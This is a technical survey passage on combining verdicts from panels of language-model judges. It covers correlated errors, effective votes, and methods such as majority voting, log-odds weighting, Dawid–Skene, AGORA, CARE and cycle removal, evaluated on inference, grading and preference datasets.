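A panel's number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, however many judges it has. In the grading example above, φ is 0.42 and the nine judges have 2.07 effective votes, even though no judge influenced another. A low number of effective votes shows that the judges make errors on the same items, whatever the reason.

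### Nine judges on three inference datasets

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families on three natural language inference datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, αNLI, the judge reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

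The labels came from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which collected 100 crowd-worker labels for each item. Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer, so the reference is the judgment of crowd workers, not experts. The items are also unusually contentious. For MNLI and SNLI, Nie and colleagues took only items on which the five original annotators had split three to two. In one, a person is gliding under a huge parachute, and the workers split 50 to 50 on whether this means the person is "falling to safety".

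Kohli tested 1,000 items from each dataset, plus 1,000 from RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the benchmark fixes in advance which is better:

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel of nine (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
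| Lift (points) | +0.2 | −6.5 | −2.5 | −2.8 |

The panel's gain on MNLI is only two items, and 11 items had tied votes, so it is not evidence of a real improvement. On the other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Kohli picked the best judge by its results on the test items themselves, which probably overstates its score by about a point. That could explain much of the gap on αNLI, but not the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

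The two best judges on MNLI were open-weight models, Qwen3-32B followed by Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made the most errors. On SNLI, a very similar task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those, while the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items. Unanimity is therefore informative, but about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong.

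All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On about half of these, they tended to choose "contradiction" where most people did not, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Of the 51, 36 were also in the third of the dataset that people disagreed about most.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding random variation to the answers did not make the judges more independent. The panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes in each case. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

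### What the 22-point gap measures

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its judges' errors had been independent. The estimate for MNLI was 94.0%, 22 points above the panel's actual accuracy. The gap was 14.0 points on SNLI and 7.6 on αNLI.

To get these estimates, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them, then recorded how often each judge in each group gave each label for each correct answer. A simulation drew each judge's vote at random from those frequencies, independently of the other judges, and counted how often the majority was right.

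Probably no judge could reach the 94% on MNLI. Nie and colleagues had new workers label 200 items from each dataset another 100 times. The new majority label matched the old one on 97% of αNLI items and 94% of SNLI items, but on only 86% of MNLI items. A perfect judge could do somewhat better than the new workers, because their majority is noisy, but it would match the original MNLI labels on at most about 93% of items. This ceiling is approximate, since the 86% is uncertain by plus or minus about 5 points. Still, some of the 22 points must come from noise in the reference labels.

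The simulation also treats all items in a group with the same correct label as equally hard for a given judge. If some of them mislead most judges, the simulation will overestimate accuracy. The theorem did this in the grading example, by 12 points, even though the judges were independent on any given item.

Judges' errors can be correlated simply because some items divide people more than others. Kohli measured this effect in the same study by simulating panels of ten people, with labels drawn at random from the 100 that each item had received. The draws for any given item are independent, yet the formula gives only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on αNLI. Those figures correspond to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, all of it due to differences between items. The models' correlations were two to five times as high. The models also shared errors on MNLI items that at least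 80% of people agreed about, where the nine judges had 2.67 effective votes.

The gap is therefore good evidence that the models fail on the same items, but it overstates what a better panel could gain. The lift is more useful to an evaluator deciding whether to pay for a panel.

### Weighted and selected panels

The Kish formula does not establish Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, because it describes the plain average of all the judges. If five judges have equal error variance, and four have error correlations of 0.8 with one another while the fifth's errors are uncorrelated with theirs, equal weights give 1.71 effective votes. Dropping three of the four similar judges raises the figure to 2.00. Keeping all five but giving the fifth judge 46% of the weight raises it to 2.18.

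The formula also leaves out accuracy. Giving the best judge all the weight counts as one vote under the formula, but on SNLI that judge alone was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the full panel.

Kohli tried three alternatives to equal voting. One, weighting by correlation, gives more weight to judges whose errors overlap less with the others'. Another, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, without correct labels.

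| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

The first row is weak evidence against weighting, because this version of it could hardly have changed the results. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ran from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were nearly equal. The five least accurate judges had a combined weight of 3.30, against 2.78 for the four most accurate, so any majority of five still won and the weights could do little except settle ties. Nine judges cannot tie on a two-choice task, so the results on those tasks are identical to those of the plain vote. Weighting by correlation was a more serious attempt, and it beat equal voting on three of the four datasets but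 scored 2.5 points lower on αNLI. None of the three methods came close to the best judge on SNLI.

Removing one judge had more effect. Six of the nine possible removals raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining eight judges reached 73.3%, 1.5 points above the best single judge, although the number of effective votes fell slightly. Kohli found this panel by trying all nine removals on the test items, so the gain may not carry over to new items.

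In *SynthAVE*, a study from Amazon, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a clear gain with a similar number of effective votes. Their judges checked whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. The panel had 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, and their average error correlation of 0.36 gives about 2.6 effective votes. The panel was right on 95.2% of 12,726 items, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

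The researchers built their reference labels in a way that favours the panel. Each item began with a label from the program that generated it. Whenever the panel agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it without review, which settled 88.9% of the items. Experts decided the rest. On the accepted items, the panel was therefore right by definition, and any single judge that disagreed with it was marked wrong.

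An expert audit of 400 accepted items implies that the panel endorsed a wrong label on about 2.1% of all items. A rough correction for these errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. The best judge would match that only if it had been right on roughly three quarters of those items. That seems unlikely because its errors correlate with the other judges', so the panel was probably more accurate than its best judge, though perhaps by only 1 or 2 points.

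Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models.

### Why 32 judges can count as two or six

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues repeated the inference tasks with 32 newer models from ten providers. By the Kish formula, the panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on αNLI. These figures are lower than those for Kohli's nine judges because the average error correlations were higher, at 0.43 to 0.49.

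The researchers argue that such a count depends on what the evaluator wants the panel to reproduce. Suppose that 60 of 100 people label an item neutral, 30 say the first sentence implies the second, and 10 see a contradiction. If the evaluator scores judges against the majority label, a judge that chooses implication is as wrong as one that chooses contradiction. An evaluator who wants to know how people's answers are split would treat those two choices differently.

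Their second measure therefore compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The panel's error is the sum of the squared differences for each item, averaged over all items. The researchers divide the error expected from one randomly chosen person by the panel's error. On MNLI the result is 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.30, so the 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would.

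A third measure counts how many distinct ways the judges depart from the human shares, regardless of how far they depart:

| Effective size of the 32-judge panel | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Match to the spread of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of departures from human labels | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The last row is the easiest to misread because variety can increase while the panel gets worse. Li and colleagues construct an example in which variety rises by 14% and the panel's error rises by 25%. The first row is the most relevant for an evaluator who needs one correct verdict per item, but none of the three rows measures lift.

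The researchers also estimate that, on the second measure, 32 judges provide at least 94% of what an unlimited number of similar judges would. They add that this limit does not apply if an evaluator selects or reweights the judges.

### Replacing top judges with weaker ones

As described earlier, replacing one or two members of a panel of top judges with lower-ranked ones raised its accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points. The study also gives the accuracy of the best single judge, which allows the comparison that matters more here:

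| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 72.0 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| All 32 judges | 68.6 | 86.5 | 93.0 |
| Five most accurate judges | 73.3 | 86.9 | 93.8 |
| Five after swaps for variety | 74.1 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Five after swaps for accuracy | 74.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 |

The researchers looked at every panel they could make by changing at most two of the original five members. To swap for variety, they kept the panels that were more accurate than the original and chose the most varied. To swap for accuracy, they chose the most accurate panel.

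The most useful result is in the third row, where the five most accurate judges, voting equally, beat the best single judge on all three datasets by 0.3 to 1.6 points (3 to 16 items in 1,000). The top seven also beat it, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but the full panel of 32 did so only on SNLI. Four of the top five are by definition weaker than the best judge, so these results suggest that adding a few good weaker judges can help where adding many does not. The researchers ranked the judges on the same items they used for scoring, but an evaluator could rank them on a separate labelled sample and build the panel the same way. None of the five-judge panel's gains is clearly larger than chance on its own.

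The last two rows are less trustworthy because the researchers chose each panel from 3,645 candidates using the same items they scored it on. Suppose two equally good panels differ on 50 items, with one right and the other wrong on each. By chance alone, the difference in their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 items. The luckiest of several thousand such panels could easily lead by 15 items or more, which is at least as large as the gain of 8 to 15 items from swapping for accuracy over the original five.

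A follow-up supports this caution. The researchers replaced six of the 32 models and repeated the selection on the full datasets of about 1,500 items each. Swapping judges for variety now raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.26 points over the baseline of top judges, again measured on the items used to choose the panels.

On SNLI, swapping judges for variety removed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of all 32, and added DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest. DeepSeek was right on only 71.2% of items by itself, 14 points behind Gemini, yet the new panel of five scored 87.1%. A panel can evidently score well with a weak judge as long as the other members outvote its mistakes.

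### Which models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the largest survey of shared errors, can help an evaluator find judges that make different errors. It draws on two public leaderboards of exam questions. Hugging Face's covers 349 models and mostly has ten answer options per question, while Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and has four. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random guesses among the wrong options would match 13% and 33% of the time.

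The researchers then used regression to separate the influences of accuracy, developer and size. The estimates below come from their coefficients. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy, and the two models come from different developers:

| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (%) | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two average models | 40 | 60 |
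| Two strong models | 45 | 74 |
| One strong, one weak | 38 | 58 |

A strong model therefore shares fewer of its wrong answers with a weak partner than with another strong model, and the difference on HELM is 16 points. But the table doesn't show how often the weak model is wrong on questions the strong one gets right.

Having the same developer raised the figure by 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Having the same architecture, which was recorded only for Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Size had little effect once the regression accounted for accuracy, but models of similar size shared slightly more wrong answers than models of very different size.

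Smaller studies also show that using judges from different developers does little to prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

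Exam questions have definite answers, which many grading tasks lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also compares 20 models' scores for how well résumés fitted job descriptions with the researchers' own ratings of 450 pairs. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, at which a panel of any size would have no more than about 1.5 effective votes. Some of that correlation comes from errors in the human ratings. If a rater scores one résumé too harshly, every model that scores it fairly appears to make the same error. Averaging several experts' ratings would reduce this effect. An evaluator with only one expert's labels will tend to overestimate how correlated the judges' errors are.

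Judges can also share errors with the models they evaluate. The same researchers had one model act as judge, using its exam answers as the key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's were counted as correct. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's developer. A panel whose members share those mistakes would accept the same wrong answers.

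Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 had the highest agreement of any pair in the survey, giving the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

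## Rules for combining judgments

An evaluator who has picked several judges still needs a rule for combining their verdicts. No rule can do much about errors that all the judges share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the rules Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. But a poor rule can easily make a panel less accurate than its best member, and some rules need far more expert labels than others.

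### Majority vote

Majority voting needs no expert labels, but it gives the weakest judge as much say as the strongest.

Suppose a strong judge with accuracy s votes on yes/no items with two weaker judges of accuracy w, and all three err independently. The outcome differs from the strong judge's verdict only when both weaker judges oppose it. They correct a mistake with probability (1 − s)w² and overturn a right answer with probability s(1 − w)². The vote therefore beats the strong judge only if:

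[w / (1 − w)]² > s / (1 − s)

The ratio p / (1 − p) is a judge's odds of being right. A judge with 80% accuracy has odds of 4, so the two weaker judges each need odds above 2, which means an accuracy above 66.7%:

| Two judges added to an 80% judge | Majority right (%) |
|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent | 82.6 |
| 65% accurate, independent | 78.7 |
| 70% accurate, always giving the same verdict | 70.0 |

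The more accurate the strong judge is, the more accurate its partners must be. A judge with 90% accuracy needs two partners that are each above 75%, and a judge with 95% accuracy needs two that are each above 81%.

Real judges' errors are not independent, but an evaluator can check the rule directly. Voting changes the strong judge's verdict only on items where both weaker judges oppose it, and it helps if the weaker judges are right on more than half of those items. The check requires a fair number of expert labels, because such items make up only 17% of the total in the first row of the table.

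### Weighting votes by log-odds

If the evaluator knows each judge's accuracy p, the judges err independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best possible rule gives each vote this weight:

weight = log [p / (1 − p)]

The answer with the larger total weight wins. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) traces this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, and Turkmen and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. Each verdict multiplies the odds of an answer by the judge's odds of being right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A judge that guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight. For K possible answers, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the weight log [(K − 1)p / (1 − p)], where p is the judge's probability of being right. This also gives random guessing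 a weight of zero.

A judge that is right on 90% of items has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right on 70% has a weight of 0.85. Two 70% judges (1.69 together) cannot outvote the 90% judge, but three that agree (2.54) can. With three independent 70% judges, the weighted panel is right on 91.0% of items, one point more than the strong judge alone. With only two, the weighted panel is right on 90%, the same as the strong judge alone, while a plain majority of the three judges would be right on 86.8%. In Li's analysis of independent judges slightly better than chance, the advantage over equal weights grows with the spread of the judges' accuracies, so weighting does little for judges of similar quality.

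Correlation makes these weights too large. If the three 70% judges always gave the same verdict, they would provide the information of one judge but have the weight of three. They would overrule the 90% judge whenever they disagreed with it, and the panel's accuracy would fall to 70%. Even if the three shared a single verdict on just one item in twenty and were independent on the rest, letting them overrule the 90% judge would cause slightly more errors than it corrected.

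Hossain and colleagues found that which voting method works better depends on whether most of the panel or only a small group shares the same errors. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data.

Estimating the weights also requires expert labels. With 100 labels, the standard error of the weight is 0.22 for a judge that is 70% accurate and 0.33 for one that is 90% accurate. The combined weight of the three weaker judges exceeds the strong judge's weight by only 0.34, so an evaluator would need about 850 labels to be reasonably sure that the three should outweigh the strong judge.

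### Means and medians

When judges give scores, the evaluator can average them. Calculating the best weights, as derived earlier, requires expert labels, but taking the plain mean or median does not.

The mean tends to cancel small, balanced errors, but one extreme score can distort it. Suppose two judges give an answer a 4, and the third judge's output is unreadable, so the software records a 0. The mean is 2.67 and the median is 4. With three judges, the median withstands one faulty score of any size, but not two.

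*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied such failures in 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters. On average, 0.6% of outputs were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of items. *ROPOLL* recommends the geometric median for judges that rate several qualities at once. This method treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. The calculation starts from the mean and repeatedly updates it, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, until the estimate stops moving. This reduces the influence of a judge whose scores look normal individually but unusual in combination, such as a 0 and a 5 where the other judges gave two middling scores.

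To test the geometric median, Acharya and colleagues used HelpSteer 2, where people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random mixtures of the lowest and highest scores. A panel of three small judges, with 38 billion parameters in total, then had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, so the median was more resistant to the faulty ratings. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55, but the researchers had also replaced 30% of its ratings, so the result doesn't show that three small judges beat a large one that is working properly. An evaluator who can detect an unreadable output can also ask the judge again.

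On undamaged scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher. In return for this small increase, the median protects against faulty judges, but only when they are a minority of the panel. If most of the judges overrate long answers, the median scores for those answers will also be too high.

Ordinary medians have no clear advantage over means on real scores. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings. The median had a slightly higher rank correlation than the mean on SummEval (0.548 against 0.543) but a lower one on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies (0.669 against 0.703), and on translations (0.427 against 0.434). Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging gave slightly higher correlations than the mean on all three (0.558, 0.705 and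 0.438).

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli also tried, dates from 1979 and works from the judges' verdicts alone:

1. For each item, use the share of votes for each label as a first estimate of the probability that the label is right.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and work out how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is true.
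3. Use these error rates to weight the votes and recalculate the probabilities for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because the agreement between independent judges depends on how accurate they are. For yes/no items with equally common labels, and judges that err equally often on both, two judges' accuracies p₁ and p₂ satisfy:

2 × (share of items they agree on) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

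If three judges are independent and better than chance, their pairwise agreement rates are enough to calculate each judge's accuracy without labels. For example, judges with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% agree on 66%, 66% and 58% of items. Those agreement rates give (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64 for the strong judge, so its accuracy p₁ is 0.90.

The calculation fails when two judges share errors. Suppose the two 70% judges have an error correlation of 0.4, close to the average in Kohli's panel on MNLI. They then agree on 75% of items instead of 58%, and the equations estimate accuracy at 85% for each of them and 73% for the strong judge. Dawid–Skene would give the most weight to the two weaker judges, and adding more unlabelled items would not correct the mistake.

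Even with independent judges, the method needs plenty of items. On a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. Ahn's AGORA method needs only five numbers per judge because it uses the order of the scores:

P(score ≥ k) = σ(αθ − β_k)

Here θ is the item's quality, α measures how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and the four thresholds β_k describe how severely the judge marks and how it uses the scale. As before, σ turns the result into a probability. AGORA estimates all of these from the scores alone, and it also uses the scores on related criteria, since an incoherent summary is often less relevant too. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings for a random 50 items and for the full datasets of 1,600 summaries, 360 replies and 19,725 translated segments:

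| | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | Translation, 50 | Translation, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five judges | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Mean without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
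| Single most-agreeing judge | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.440 | 0.415 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean on all three tasks with 50 items, but better on all three with the full data. AGORA beat both methods throughout. On summaries and translations, however, an evaluator could get most of AGORA's advantage over the mean by dropping the judge that agreed least with the others.

The last row is the closest the study comes to a comparison with a single judge. On SummEval, the judge that agreed most with the others had a higher correlation than the mean of all five, and AGORA's correlation was only 0.008 higher than that judge's. On the other two tasks, AGORA beat the judge that agreed most with the others by 0.057 and 0.024. An evaluator with expert labels might have picked a better judge, so AGORA's gain over the strongest judge could be smaller. Ahn also warns that the method inherits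 any bias that all the judges share.

### Modelling a shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate shared bias from quality. Their model treats each judge's score as a mixture of influences:

score = a × quality + b × confounder + noise

A confounder is anything other than quality that affects several judges at once, such as an answer's length. The weights a and b differ between judges. CARE estimates them without labels:

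1. For each pair of judges, measure how closely their scores are related once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split these relationships into direct links between a few judges and broad patterns that involve many.
3. Treat the strongest broad pattern as quality and the others as confounders.
4. Score each item using the judges' weights on the quality pattern.

This version, CARE-SVD, is for numerical scores. A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes/no labels and pairwise choices. It sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and separates quality from the confounder using how the groups' verdicts vary together.

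The third step is the weak point because CARE will treat length as quality if the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking with a small set of human-rated items when this seems likely.

They tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six scoring tasks, CARE-SVD's average error was 5% to 33% lower than that of the plain mean. On six tasks with two possible answers, the percentages of correct verdicts were:

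| | Chatbot Arena | CivilComments | PKU-Better | PKU-Safer | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Mean score | 55.1 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 54.6 | 73.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

In CivilComments, judges decide whether a comment is toxic, and in the other tasks they decide which of two texts is better or safer. Dawid–Skene ranged from 10 points above majority voting to 15 points below it, as one would expect if judges shared errors more on some tasks than on others. CARE-Tensor beat the mean on all six tasks, by 1 to 13 points. CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three, so an evaluator has to match the version of CARE to the task.

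These comparisons do not show lift because they are with other rules rather than the best single judge. The gains were also smaller in Ahn's tests with five judges per panel, where CARE exceeded the mean by 0.016 on SummEval, 0.006 on Topical-Chat and 0.003 on translations. Five judges may be too few to separate quality from a shared bias.

### Weights that change from item to item

All the rules so far give a judge's verdict much the same weight whatever the item is about. In *RAL2M*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which judges to trust on each item. Five open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters decided whether a stored answer matched a customer's question. The combining model takes in their yes/no verdicts and a numerical summary of the question. It estimates each judge's competence on that kind of question, then adjusts the estimates using the verdicts.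 It also learns from labelled examples which combinations of judges tend to mislead.

The full model was right on 70.7% of test questions. The best single judge was right on about 64% and majority voting on 60.2%. A simpler model that also adjusted the weights to the question, but ignored how the judges' errors were related, reached 64.2%. Most of the lift therefore depended on learning how the judges' verdicts fit together, which took a great many labels:

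| Labelled questions used for training | 5,756 | 17,300 | 28,800 | 40,300 | 51,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.5 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 69.1 |

With 5,756 labels, the model did worse than majority voting, which needs no labels. The researchers could collect that many because language models wrote the questions and people only had to check them. Few evaluators could collect as many expert grades, but Hong and colleagues expect a single subject area to need far fewer.

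Some of the lift may come from training rather than from combining judges. The model was trained on tens of thousands of examples of the task, while the single judges were not trained on any. Adding judges did help in a separate experiment, where accuracy rose from 65.8% with two judges to 70.9% with all five. A fairer test would also train a model whose only inputs are the question and the best judge's verdict.

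### Removing contradictions from pairwise choices

Judges that compare answers in pairs can contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each of a set of coding problems, its choices contained at least one such cycle on 64% of the problems. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, combine several judges' choices and remove the cycles, without using any expert labels. They call the method PGED, for preference graph ensemble and denoising:

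1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison.
2. Add up the judges' arrows, so that each arrow's strength is the number of votes behind it.
3. Remove the weakest set of arrows that will break every cycle. Finding the best set is slow, so a faster approximate method does this.
4. Rank each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of arrows.

Suppose three judges prefer A to B by 3 votes to 0, B to C by 3 to 0, and C to A by 2 to 1. Dropping the majority preference for C over A overrules only two votes and leaves the order A, B, C.

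Hu and colleagues used three small judges (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B) to choose the best of ten answers that the larger Qwen2 72B had written to each question. They compared the small judges with Qwen2 72B acting as the judge of its own answers. The figures are average scores of the chosen answers on five benchmarks of coding, mathematics and general tasks:

| | Cycles left in | Cycles removed | Gain from removal |
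|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B alone | 53.07 | 55.02 | +1.95 |
| Three small judges | 54.87 | 56.98 | +2.11 |
| Gain from using the three | +1.80 | +1.96 | |

The panel of small judges scored 3.91 points higher than the unaided large judge, but about half of that lead comes from removing cycles, which an evaluator can also do with the large judge alone. With cycles removed from both, which is the fair comparison, the panel scored 56.98 and the large judge 55.02. That lead of about 2 points is notable because each small judge alone, with cycles removed, scored only 53.3 to 53.6. The panel was ahead on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. These scores measure the quality of the chosen answers, not agreement with experts.

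In a second experiment, the panel included the best single judge. Four larger open-weight judges ranked 30 models, and the reference was AlpacaEval's published ranking. With cycles removed, the panel's correlation with the reference was 72.5 (100 is perfect), compared with 70.4 for the best judge alone.

Removing cycles corrects inconsistency but not bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer produces no cycles, so PGED would leave its choices unchanged.

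### Vetoes and corrections for lenient judges

A small set of human labels lets an evaluator correct a bias that the whole panel shares. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this for judges that accept almost everything. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. Experts labelled about 6,000 comments by six of the models and found 7.6% of them invalid, so a judge that accepted every comment would be right 92.4% of the time. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

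When judges are this lenient, a rejection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance. With acceptance rates of 96% for valid comments and 75% for invalid ones, an acceptance is only 1.3 times as likely for a valid comment as for an invalid one. A rejection is about six times as likely for an invalid comment as for a valid one. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which marks a comment invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it.

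The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The largest error across the six labelled models was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto, after they had repaired badly formatted outputs. Both rules used the same 14 judges, so the improvement comes entirely from changing the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold of 4 using the same six models they tested it on, so it may work less well on new ones.

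The veto is much less reliable for individual comments. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Because valid comments are much more common, only about 36% of the comments it rejected were invalid. The estimate of the overall share can still be good because the two kinds of error partly cancel. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid comments, since between 26% and 29% of them passed all 14 judges.

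Their second method corrects the estimated share directly. If g is the true share of valid comments, the share that a judge accepts should be:

P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

Here v⁺ is the proportion of valid comments the judge accepts and v⁻ the proportion of invalid ones it rejects. Suppose labelled examples show that v⁺ is 0.97 and v⁻ is 0.25, and the judge accepts 92% of a new model's comments. Solving for g gives (0.92 − 0.75) / 0.22 = 0.77, so about 77% of the comments are valid. Dividing by 0.22 also magnifies noise, so a one-point change in the judge's acceptance rate would move the estimate by 4.5 points. Using several judges can average out some of this noise.

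Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once, using the expert labels to determine the judges' error rates. Without any labels, the worst error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments, roughly 1,000 items, reduced it to about the veto's level, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points. Comparing that 1.2 with the veto's 2.8 favors the method, because fitting on five models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average of single errors, while 2.8 is the worst of six. The comparison also left the single judges uncorrected, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required 14 judges.

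The correction does not produce verdicts on individual comments. It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which is doubtful because judges tend to favour models from their own family. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judges' error rates into the estimate, but allows those rates to differ between kinds of output.

### Correcting one judge before adding others

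Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use human labels to correct one judge at a time. Their method, Bridge, assumes that a person's grade depends on a hidden preference Zʰ and that the judge's score depends on a distorted version of it:

Zˡ = βZʰ + γX

X stands for features of the answer, such as length, that influence the judge differently from people, and γ is the size of each difference. To fit the model, the evaluator takes the judge's probabilities for all possible scores and converts them into a single number, Zˡ. An ordinal regression then predicts the human grades from Zˡ and any features, giving a corrected probability for each grade.

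The researchers tested Bridge on six judges with 20 to 320 human labels, using graded answers from BigGen Bench and pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena. Even without features, the correction made the judges more accurate on average and brought their probabilities closer to the human grades. A logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also improved on the uncorrected scores, and Bridge did at least as well as the regression. Putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

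None of these gains required a second judge. An evaluator who uses human labels to weight a panel should use the same labels to correct the strongest judge in a similar way before measuring how much the panel improves on it, as in the earlier test for complementarity.

Measuring rank correlation also helps to separate the two kinds of gain. Without features, Bridge moves the boundaries between grades but keeps the items in the same order, so it cannot improve rank correlation. If a panel has a higher rank correlation than the strongest judge, moving the boundaries cannot explain the difference, but averaging out that judge's noise might.

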